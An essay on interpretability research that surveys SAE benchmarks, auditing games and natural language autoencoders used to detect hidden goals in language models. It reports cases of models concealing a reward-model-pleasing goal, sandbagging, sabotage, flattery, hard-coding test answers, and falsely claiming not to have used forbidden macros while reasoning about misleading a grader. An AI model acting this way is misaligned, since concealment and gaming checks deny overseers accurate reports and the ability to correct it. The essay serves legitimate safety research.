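To test steering, the researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction, such as a request for advice, and tried to make it work in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

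score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method cannot do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse at both steering and detection than vectors made by subtracting averages, the method from the city example. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, and it was competitive on both tasks.

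A language model wrote the labels in *AxBench* after reading texts in which each item was active. If a label is wrong, the SAE gets a bad score for failing to steer towards something the item never represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to find better labels using the tags that people attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for items whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball", discarded rare tags and items that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each item.

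With these labels, SAEs steered far better than in the original benchmark. On several forums they matched the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though prompting was still better. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the authors' own description of their results as a "partial rebuttal" is more accurate.

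Some of the improvement may have come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs with its old score. Still, the gap between SAEs and prompting at introducing the concept mostly closed, so the labels evidently mattered.

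Jørgensen and Hansen answered a narrower question than the one a developer faces. They started with a dictionary and kept the items with the clearest meanings, whereas a developer who wants to steer a model away from sabotage starts with that concept, which the dictionary may not contain. They describe SAE steering as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They think it is useful for research because it lets people check whether an item does what its label suggests.

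Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAE dictionaries, in December 2025, nine months after the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The release is consistent with that decision. Smith and colleagues had said that SAEs would stay in the team's toolkit, and the DeepMind researchers welcomed infrastructure that makes later work on proxy tasks faster. Public dictionaries do this by sparing other researchers from training their own, which makes SAEs one of the easier methods to try.

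### Scores for the explanation itself

Researchers can also judge a method by how well its account of a network fits the network. In SAE research, this usually meant reconstruction error. If *a* is the original list of activations and *â* is the version that the SAE rebuilds, a common form of training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* · (number of items used)

where *λ* is the penalty for each item. Suppose the activations for "Lyon" are (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and an SAE rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) from four items. The squared differences add up to 0.05. With a penalty of 0.01 per item, the total is 0.09. A perfect reconstruction from ten items would score 0.10, so training would slightly prefer the imperfect one.

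The DeepMind team's 2024 SAE designs lowered this error, but the team could not say how useful a given improvement was. Zero error is very unlikely, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to become useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. In the harmful-request experiment, for example, the information missing from the reconstruction made almost no difference on familiar prompts but a noticeable difference on new ones.

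Measures of how understandable the items are also have flaws. A common procedure asks a language model to label each item, tests how well the label predicts when the item is active, and averages the results over the dictionary. Smith and colleagues describe an SAE that would get an excellent score without explaining anything. Most of its items would each respond to one particular pair of words, which is easy to label, while a small group of unintelligible items would rebuild the activations. They recommend giving more weight to items that are active more often, which would lower this SAE's score.

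In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for stricter measures, including one that tests whether a feature's label is complete. If a feature is labelled "city", another person or a model predicts from the label alone how active it should be at each word, and the researchers replace the real values with these predictions. If the feature also carried the difference between capitals and other cities, the network will get worse at something, which shows that the label is incomplete.

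Another kind of evaluation tests whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it accounts for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the strict version, called causal scrubbing, researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete.

Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest such measures, which he takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. A test that every method fails can't show which one is better, so in practice the feedback comes from weaker measures. Gao suggests using these for now and gradually making them stricter. He also admits that researchers have little incentive to adopt a stricter measure, because their results will then look no more impressive than earlier results on an easier one. He wants the field to give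 more credit for rigour.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in all, and the researchers did not try to explain the model's other main components. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao says a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

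The new circuits also passed a somewhat harder test of faithfulness. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the whole range of training text, while the older work averaged only over text for the task. The new test is still weaker than causal scrubbing.

However, the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while Gao's came from models his group trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Even in these, a randomly chosen neuron is generally much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits. Gao guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models, and hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as a step towards larger ones. So far he has shown that some behaviours of specially built models have simple and fairly faithful explanations.

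*AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, tests whether methods can fully explain very small models. It presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than the GPT-2 XL model whose neurons Cammarata examined. At this size, nobody can blame a failure on a lack of computing power or the number of parts. If ambitious methods can't explain models this small, they are unlikely to explain larger ones, though success would not show that the same approach works on Gemini.

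One commenter under Gao's post doubted that anyone could define the goal of ambitious interpretability. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter also saw little reason to distinguish ambitious from pragmatic interpretability if the goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods give. Gao had already conceded that he has no watertight definition of full understanding, but pointed out that AI capabilities advanced rapidly without a precise definition of AGI.

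Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs is an argument against judging methods by reconstruction error. It doesn't apply directly to faithfulness, which tests whether an explanation is right, but the DeepMind researchers' broader objection applies to both measures. They think ambitious work should have to show results on tasks like any other approach, and a faithful circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" doesn't yet do anything a safety team needs.

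### What a loss to a baseline shows

The results against SAEs do not by themselves justify dropping them. That inference requires assuming that the experiments used SAEs properly and that a good SAE would have won. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that *AxBench* partly measured bad labels, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt the second assumption after their own experiment. They had thought that harmful intent was a simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, but it may depend on many concepts at once and on the values of the people who label the data. If so, even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe.

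The researchers also considered explanations that would make SAEs easier to fix. The dictionary may lack some necessary concepts or represent them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so that a probe using only a few items is no more likely to pick out the real ones. If training is the problem, more research could help, but a basic mismatch between dictionary items and the concepts people want to detect would be much harder to repair. The experiment could not show which explanations were correct, and the researchers guessed that several were.

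For this reason Smith and colleagues gave little weight to any single negative result, including their own, and more to the number of such results. SAEs had performed disappointingly in probing, steering and making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour. The clear successes mostly involved rather special tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of search pattern in code. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it should be easier to find important tasks on which they outperform other methods. Google DeepMind later mentioned a counterexample in which SAEs seemed better at recognising personal information, although they did worse on English text.

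This supports the DeepMind team's conclusion that SAEs were not useful enough to justify as much effort as the field was putting into them. The team didn't conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. Losing to a method that takes much less effort is good evidence for the more modest conclusion, because a tool's value depends on what it adds to the tools people already have.

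New methods are harder to judge. People have refined logistic regression for decades, so a two-year-old technique will often lose to it even if the technique will eventually work better. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that someone will fix. Their example is Matryoshka SAEs, which used a fairly small change in training to greatly reduce feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature, such as one for cities, fails to respond to "Paris" because a more specific feature responds instead.

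The authors therefore recommend projects that pick a known flaw, work out its cause and check that a change has reduced it. A young method can make progress this way before it beats any baseline. Failed comparisons can also be useful. After one group failed to remove knowledge with SAEs, other researchers turned its experiment into a standard test for new SAEs.

A comparison with baselines also requires a question chosen in advance. *AxBench* specified the target concept for every method and provided 144 labelled examples for the supervised ones. SAEs don't require a concept to be specified, and the DeepMind team values them mainly for discovery. For a concept that researchers can already name, the team recommends building a dataset instead of using an SAE, as Anthropic did with its contrasting prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

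Google DeepMind's researchers also apply the rule more strictly to some projects than to others. They consider baselines crucial when a project claims to have found a better method. When it claims to explain something about a model, they care more about whether the explanation makes predictions that come true. In the study of reasoning models, for example, they did not think it very important to compare the students' method for finding differences between two models with other methods.

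### Metrics that replace the goal

By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A team that spends a year raising its score on a lie-detection task may end up with a detector for the quirks of that task. The DeepMind authors accept this, which is one reason they use the word "proxy". They tell researchers to keep looking for ways a method could improve on the task without advancing the North Star, and to test their methods on different data.

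Internal measures have the same weakness, as the SAE with unintelligible working parts shows, and so does the scoring in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the requested concept, or something close to it, but received no points for it from the language model judge. Anyone who optimised for that score would partly be optimising for the judge's quirks. Goodhart's law applies to both tasks and internal measures, but a task linked to a North Star at least gives researchers something to check the score against.

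Yogesh makes a different complaint in the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. The post imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether they have changed some outcome, such as the rate of deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but Yogesh expects researchers to neglect the first, because a higher number is easier to recognise as progress than a better understanding. They would then put in the extra effort of working with internals, get worse results than people who only change the prompt, and drop the lines of research that might have taught them something.

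The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic warned that users cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the translator might describe things that are not there. Yogesh concludes that the method explains little about how the model works and might mislead people who use it to monitor the model.

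The worry is reasonable, but the example only weakly supports it. Yogesh doesn't show crowding out, which would require evidence that Anthropic gave up a more informative line of research because this one scored better. A method can also usefully suggest what a model may be thinking, even if researchers have to confirm it another way. And Google DeepMind advises changing the prompt when that works better than interpretability tools, so researchers who follow this advice at least avoid wasted effort. They could still drop the research that taught them most if nobody gives them credit for it.

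Google DeepMind responds that a proxy task, such as finding a model organism's hidden goal, can measure understanding directly. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict something that would otherwise be surprising. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. If somebody understands why a model is acting deceptively, they should be able to name a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. By this standard, Ben's puzzle does have a task, because his prediction about removing the user's job would count as one.

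Such tests lower the risk that Yogesh describes, but people can pass them without understanding much. There are many ways to find a vector that stops a model from saying "I don't know", and most of them reveal nothing about how it recognises a name. The DeepMind researchers were impressed by the items for known and unknown names because the search that found them had nothing to do with refusing to answer. They have a similar reservation about the best-known hidden-goal experiment. The investigators had access to a dataset that included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to give the model its goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

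## Finding problems that nobody thought to look for

The investigators in the hidden-goal experiment knew that the model had a hidden goal, but not what it was. Developers who examine a new model can't be sure whether it has one. They can test for deception, blackmail and sabotage because somebody has already thought of those problems. Nobody can write a test for an unknown unknown, which is a problem that nobody has thought of yet.

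Researchers can build a probe or a benchmark only for a concept that somebody has already named. Future models will have some dangerous properties that nobody has named, so researchers who want to find them must do some exploring without a target.

### Testing the premises

The claim about named concepts is right for probes, because training one requires labelled examples, such as cities and words that aren't cities. Benchmarks are less restrictive, because a test of behaviour can catch a problem by its effects. A honeypot that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone will catch a model that blackmails to survive, because it misread its instructions, or from a motive nobody has named. People or another language model can also read a model's conversations and look for anything strange. So the claim holds fully only for problems whose effects no existing test measures and no reader would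 notice, such as a model that behaves well in every test but would act differently in real use.

Nobody can give an example of a danger that is still unnamed, so the evidence that such dangers exist has to come from past surprises. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) mentions that when Claude Opus 4 talks to a copy of itself for long enough, it very often starts expressing what the company calls "spiritual bliss". It is hard to imagine a tester writing an evaluation for this beforehand. But the behaviour isn't obviously dangerous, so it is better evidence that models have unexpected properties than that some of those properties will do harm. It would be surprising if none ever did, but that is an extrapolation.

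The conclusion also leaves open how much untargeted searching researchers should do and whether they should look inside the model. It doesn't favour following one's curiosity either, because a search without a target can still be systematic. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of Olah's thinking when he was at OpenAI, describes his team as aiming for tools that catch problems reliably and don't have to "get lucky".

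### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs suit this kind of search. They say SAEs did worse than simple baselines on tasks where the researcher supplied the concept, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, but did well on tasks where the aim was to find the concept.

One example concerns news headlines and the number of clicks each received. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick out the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label those features. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found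 them more helpful.

The researchers can then test the idea without the SAE by marking which headlines express surprise and checking whether those headlines got more clicks. If the feature was mislabeled or missed half the relevant headlines, this check will usually reveal the problem, though the researchers will have wasted some work. A faulty feature does more damage in a probe or a steering vector, where the result depends on it directly. An SAE can therefore be good at suggesting ideas even if it is poor at monitoring.

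Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weaker sense than "unknown unknown". Surprise is a familiar concept, and the researcher has already asked what makes people click but doesn't know the answer. With an unknown unknown, the researcher hasn't asked the question yet, unless "What is wrong with this model?" counts as one.

Their other main example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that used close relatives of SAEs. It found that Claude Haiku 3.5 planned the rhyme in a couplet before writing any of the second line, though a model that produces one token at a time might have improvised until it needed a rhyme. The couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model finished it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, the researchers found an active feature for words that rhyme with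 "it" and another for "rabbit". They confirmed the planning by intervening on the model.

A researcher could have trained a probe for likely rhymes, but would first have had to suspect that the model was planning them. The feature's precision also mattered because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a feature for animals in general would have made it hard to tell planning from improvisation. The same study examined how the model adds 36 and 59, and found a method few people would have guessed. One feature represented the final digit 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and together they gave 95.

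### Why browsing is not enough

Both discoveries began with a small piece of text or a measurable outcome, which greatly narrowed the search. Browsing a whole dictionary is much less promising. Consider an illustrative case in which a dictionary has 1,000,000 features and ten of them bear on a problem that nobody knows about. If a researcher reads 1,000 features at random, the expected number of relevant ones is

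1,000 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.01

She has about a 1% chance of seeing one. She would have to read about 67,000 to have a 50% chance, which would take over 1,100 hours at a minute each. She would also have to recognise the relevant feature.

She can do better by comparing the model before and after a stage of training and reading only the features whose activity changed most. Suppose this leaves 2,000 features, including five of the ten relevant ones. If she reads 1,000 of these at random, she can expect to find 2.5 relevant features, 250 times as many as before. But the filter has excluded the other five, perhaps because they come from an earlier stage of training. She still has to guess which stage introduced the problem, even though she doesn't have to guess what the problem is.

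Anthropic used this kind of comparison to find some of its test-awareness features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditBench* that this result may be optimistic. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of the model, while a flaw that develops throughout training may be spread more widely.

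### Auditing games

Researchers can test whether a search would catch a hidden problem by planting one and asking other people to find it. Olah's team at OpenAI played such auditing games with image models. One researcher might change a network so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another would then have to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

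In March 2025, Marks and colleagues played the game with a language model whose hidden goal was to please the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, even where the reward model was wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this goal. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes and a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

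Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. That is impressive for such an open question, but the training data contained documents that described the goal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to this data. Searching a company's training data for signs of trouble is a sensible way to audit a model, but an ordinary model's data is unlikely to include a document that explains the flaw.

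People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent, a language model with tools for chatting to the target model, searching its training data and examining its internals. In one transcript, the agent suspected from the target's internals that the target recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the target said to pack bottled water. The agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

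Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and data search were the key to winning. But Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. The SAE's training data also mattered, since agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on a corpus without the fake documents.

The company's red-teaming agent searched more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations at once and looking for anything worrying. Anthropic reports that the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Nobody can calculate its success rate on flaws that weren't planted, because nobody knows how many there are.

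### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench* gives a better comparison of tools because it tests them on many planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

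An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
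| Many varied first words for the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target model's internals. In each, another language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them on the target and returns all the results. When the investigating agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

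Tools that used the models' internals helped only with the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and with the weaker of the two methods for training them not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they made results slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models, though they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. Two of the prompting tools raised the count to 15.

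These results count against the distinction Peng and colleagues draw between discovering concepts and acting on known ones, because the agent in *AuditBench* had to discover a concept and SAEs still helped little. SAEs may be more useful for discovery than for other tasks, even if other tools are better for discovery.

The benchmark wasn't a full test of SAEs, however. The researchers used one public SAE at one layer and took the features from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE turned up a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have connected the feature to the faked solutions.

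There is also evidence that looking only at behaviour can fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming, which can look exactly like models that can't do the task.

The *AuditBench* agent was told that every target had a planted behaviour. A real auditor must also be able to conclude that a model is fine. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by including harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the test covered only five models, and none of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing.

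### Translating activations into sentences

An SAE gives an auditor a list of labels, and somebody still has to work out what they imply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted something that people could read directly. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original, and measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

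FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²)

Here *a* is the original activation, *â* is the rebuilt one and *ā* is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.10 between *a* and *ā*, and 0.03 between *a* and *â*, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries of text written by another Claude model. In some early runs without this step, the output became garbled while the score kept rising.

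The finished descriptions read well but contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check this only for claims about the text, though. Nobody can look up what a model was thinking, so auditors who apply these rules of thumb to claims about its thoughts are assuming that the same patterns hold.

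NLAs did well at the Marks game, even though their training text contained none of the fake Oxford documents. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden goal without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on the same ordinary text revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

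This largely answers the objection that the training data revealed the answer, but the researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

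In July 2026, Anthropic reported another way to read unspoken concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, explains that the method measures the average effect of a model's activations on its later outputs across many contexts. This shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them.

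The paper compares this set of concepts to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the set, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked Claude's use of the set, it still chatted normally but lost its more advanced abilities. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the set in a band of the model's middle layers. The work developed partly in response to their questions, so it drew on both an existing theory of the brain and open exploration.

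An auditor could use the method to list concepts that a model represents internally but hasn't mentioned, without choosing the concepts in advance. But it finds only concepts that the model could put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same worry about NLAs. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

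### Reading transcripts

Google DeepMind's team looks for surprises with less effort by having language models read training transcripts and flag anything weird. This is how it found the frustrated passages in Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement-learning transcripts. The team explains that if this stage of training reinforced a behaviour in the final model, the behaviour probably occurred in some of the transcripts. A behaviour from an earlier stage might not appear in them.

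Reading transcripts requires no dictionary, chosen layer or access to activations. It can also be used on the long chains of reasoning that make recent models hard to study from the inside. But it reveals a problem only if the problem leaves a trace in the text and the reader finds that trace odd. If a model gives a normal answer for a bad reason that it never writes down, the transcript may look ordinary.

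Researchers can also combine SAEs with transcript reading. DeepMind's post describes a study by Jiang and colleagues of Grok 4, an xAI model. They fed Grok 4's answers to an open model, applied SAEs to the open model's activations, and compared the results with those for other companies' models. They found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious. They did not need access to Grok 4's internals because they used the SAE to analyse text, much as in the headlines example.

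### Flaws that nobody planted

The auditing games show that people can find planted flaws. There is also some evidence, though less, that people can find real flaws that nobody foresaw.

The clearest case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language on very slight evidence. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer left untranslated by mistake, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

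Nobody had planted this flaw, and the faulty examples confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA. But the developers already knew something was wrong because they had seen a model answer English speakers in Russian, and the NLA helped them find the cause.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to an unknown unknown. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. A careful reader could have noticed the false line, but the NLA descriptions also contained reasoning about how to mislead the grader, none of which appeared in what the model wrote. However, the evidence for that reasoning comes mostly from the NLA, and researchers had already named the problem of misleading a grader.

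NLAs also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test when it didn't say so. The rate of suspicion they detected was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. This matters for anyone who relies on the evaluations, but the researchers were looking for test awareness, so they found a known concept where it hadn't been seen before.

Other surprises came from text alone. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs to examine human ratings of AI answers, of the kind developers use to train models. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers who train on such ratings could pass these preferences on to a model without knowing it. The problem is real and potentially harmful, but it was in the data, so the researchers could find it without examining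 the internals of the model that would learn from it.

None of these cases involved researchers looking inside a model that seemed healthy and discovering a dangerous property of a kind nobody had considered. Transcript readers and red-teamers have found real oddities with less effort. So far, studying internals has been more useful for explaining strange behaviour that somebody has already noticed. This use is closer to how Lindsey's team describes its work than to an open search for hidden dangers.

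That record is weak evidence against open search. Researchers have had good tools for reading large models for only a few years, and today's models may contain few dangers that don't show in their behaviour. More capable models might contain more. But DeepMind's researchers caution that interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights and bad at finding everything. Even a thorough search that found no problems would not show that a model had none.

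### How much of the value lies in discovery

Interpretability researchers disagree about how important it is to use their work to discover unanticipated problems. In an online exchange about SAEs, one researcher estimated that this accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and he suspected that Nanda and his colleagues would say nearly all.

He thought most of the value lay in controlling something researchers can already name but can't isolate in their data. Suppose a model always tells people the right answer in training. It may be reporting what it believes or what it expects the person to believe. As long as the person is right, both mechanisms produce the same answers, so no set of labels can separate them. If researchers could find both mechanisms inside the model, they might be able to remove the unwanted one. The training set in which every polite reply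 uses British spelling poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice, because researchers who put as much effort into the data as into interpretability could probably produce examples that distinguish the two, such as questions that people tend to get wrong. If so, discovery makes up a larger share of what interpretability can add, though the absolute amount may still be small.

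The same exchange raised the question of whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to internals nor extensive preparation. *AuditBench* has since provided some evidence that they don't, at least with current agents and planted flaws. The NLA results are more encouraging, but they come from one hidden goal and a few cases inside one company. The 35% figure was a personal guess, and nobody has yet replaced it with a measurement.

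## Building intuition by exploring a model, and the risk of false understanding

Any estimate of interpretability's value for discovery counts what researchers find, but exploring a model may also improve their judgment. Someone who has spent weeks reading a model's features may afterwards be quicker to see which of ten odd results deserves an experiment, even if those weeks produced nothing worth publishing.

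Intuition here means a trained ability to guess which hypotheses and experiments are worth trying. Researchers often call it taste, and they still need it after they have chosen a project. For example, Ben noticed that his steering vector failed in conversations that mentioned a job. He had no rule for deciding what to do next and no time to try everything, so he had to guess whether the pattern was worth pursuing or a coincidence, and which experiment would settle the question.

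### What browsing could teach

Browsing a feature dictionary lets a researcher practise guessing what features represent. She opens a feature, reads the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Then she types a sentence of her own and sees within seconds whether the feature responds. After a few hundred guesses, she should be better at predicting which labels will prove accurate.

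She has far fewer examples of larger decisions to learn from. She may find out only after months whether a project was a good idea, and even then she may not be able to tell bad judgement from bad luck. So browsing probably improves her judgement about single features and experiments faster than her judgement about projects. She can improve her judgement about projects somewhat faster by guessing what an experienced colleague will advise before she asks, and by writing down her predictions so that she can't misremember them.

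In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn give a different reason for looking at raw examples. They think interpretability researchers still have to find out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number is little help with that. In a mature science, experiments usually decide between a few hypotheses that everyone already knows. A gravitational-wave experiment, for instance, can compare general relativity with a rival theory. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines couldn't have worked this way, because nobody would have considered nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similar stage, since researchers still argue about whether "feature" is the right basic concept.

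A single number can also mislead. Anscombe's quartet, a standard example from statistics, consists of four small datasets that have the same average, spread and correlation but look very different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn report a case from their group's research on dictionaries, in which a change to the training looked very promising on the usual summary measures. The researchers learned that these measures were misleading only when they later looked at the features themselves.

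Looking at examples has no built-in equivalent of a significance test, so Olah and Jermyn propose a criterion they call the signal of structure. A pattern counts as real if it is too complex to be noise and cannot have come from anything except the object under study. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, because neither chance nor a faulty lens produces walls and chambers. His observation would have been just as convincing if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and not reported them.

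The requirement about other sources is the difficult one for interpretability. Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. These maps can look impressively detailed, but much of the detail comes from the original image. The same problem arises when researchers feed text to a language model and study the result, because the text has plenty of its own structure.

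### Whether browsing improves later research

No published study seems to have measured whether browsing features makes people better at interpretability research. In a simple study, half of a group of new researchers could spend a month exploring a model while the others read papers, and then all of them could predict the results of fifty experiments they hadn't seen. Without such a study, the case for browsing rests on researchers' impressions and on success stories such as the Assistant Axis. We can't tell from these stories whether the researchers had good intuition or were lucky, because nobody records the equally confident hunches that failed.

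Google DeepMind's researchers agree that exploration needs taste, but their advice suggests that people may acquire it through more focused projects. They recommend such projects to anyone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting, because they expect the skills learned there to make later exploration more productive. They also tell explorers to stop every few days and ask what the main idea is, and to review the project at the end of the agreed period, ideally with someone who isn't working on it.

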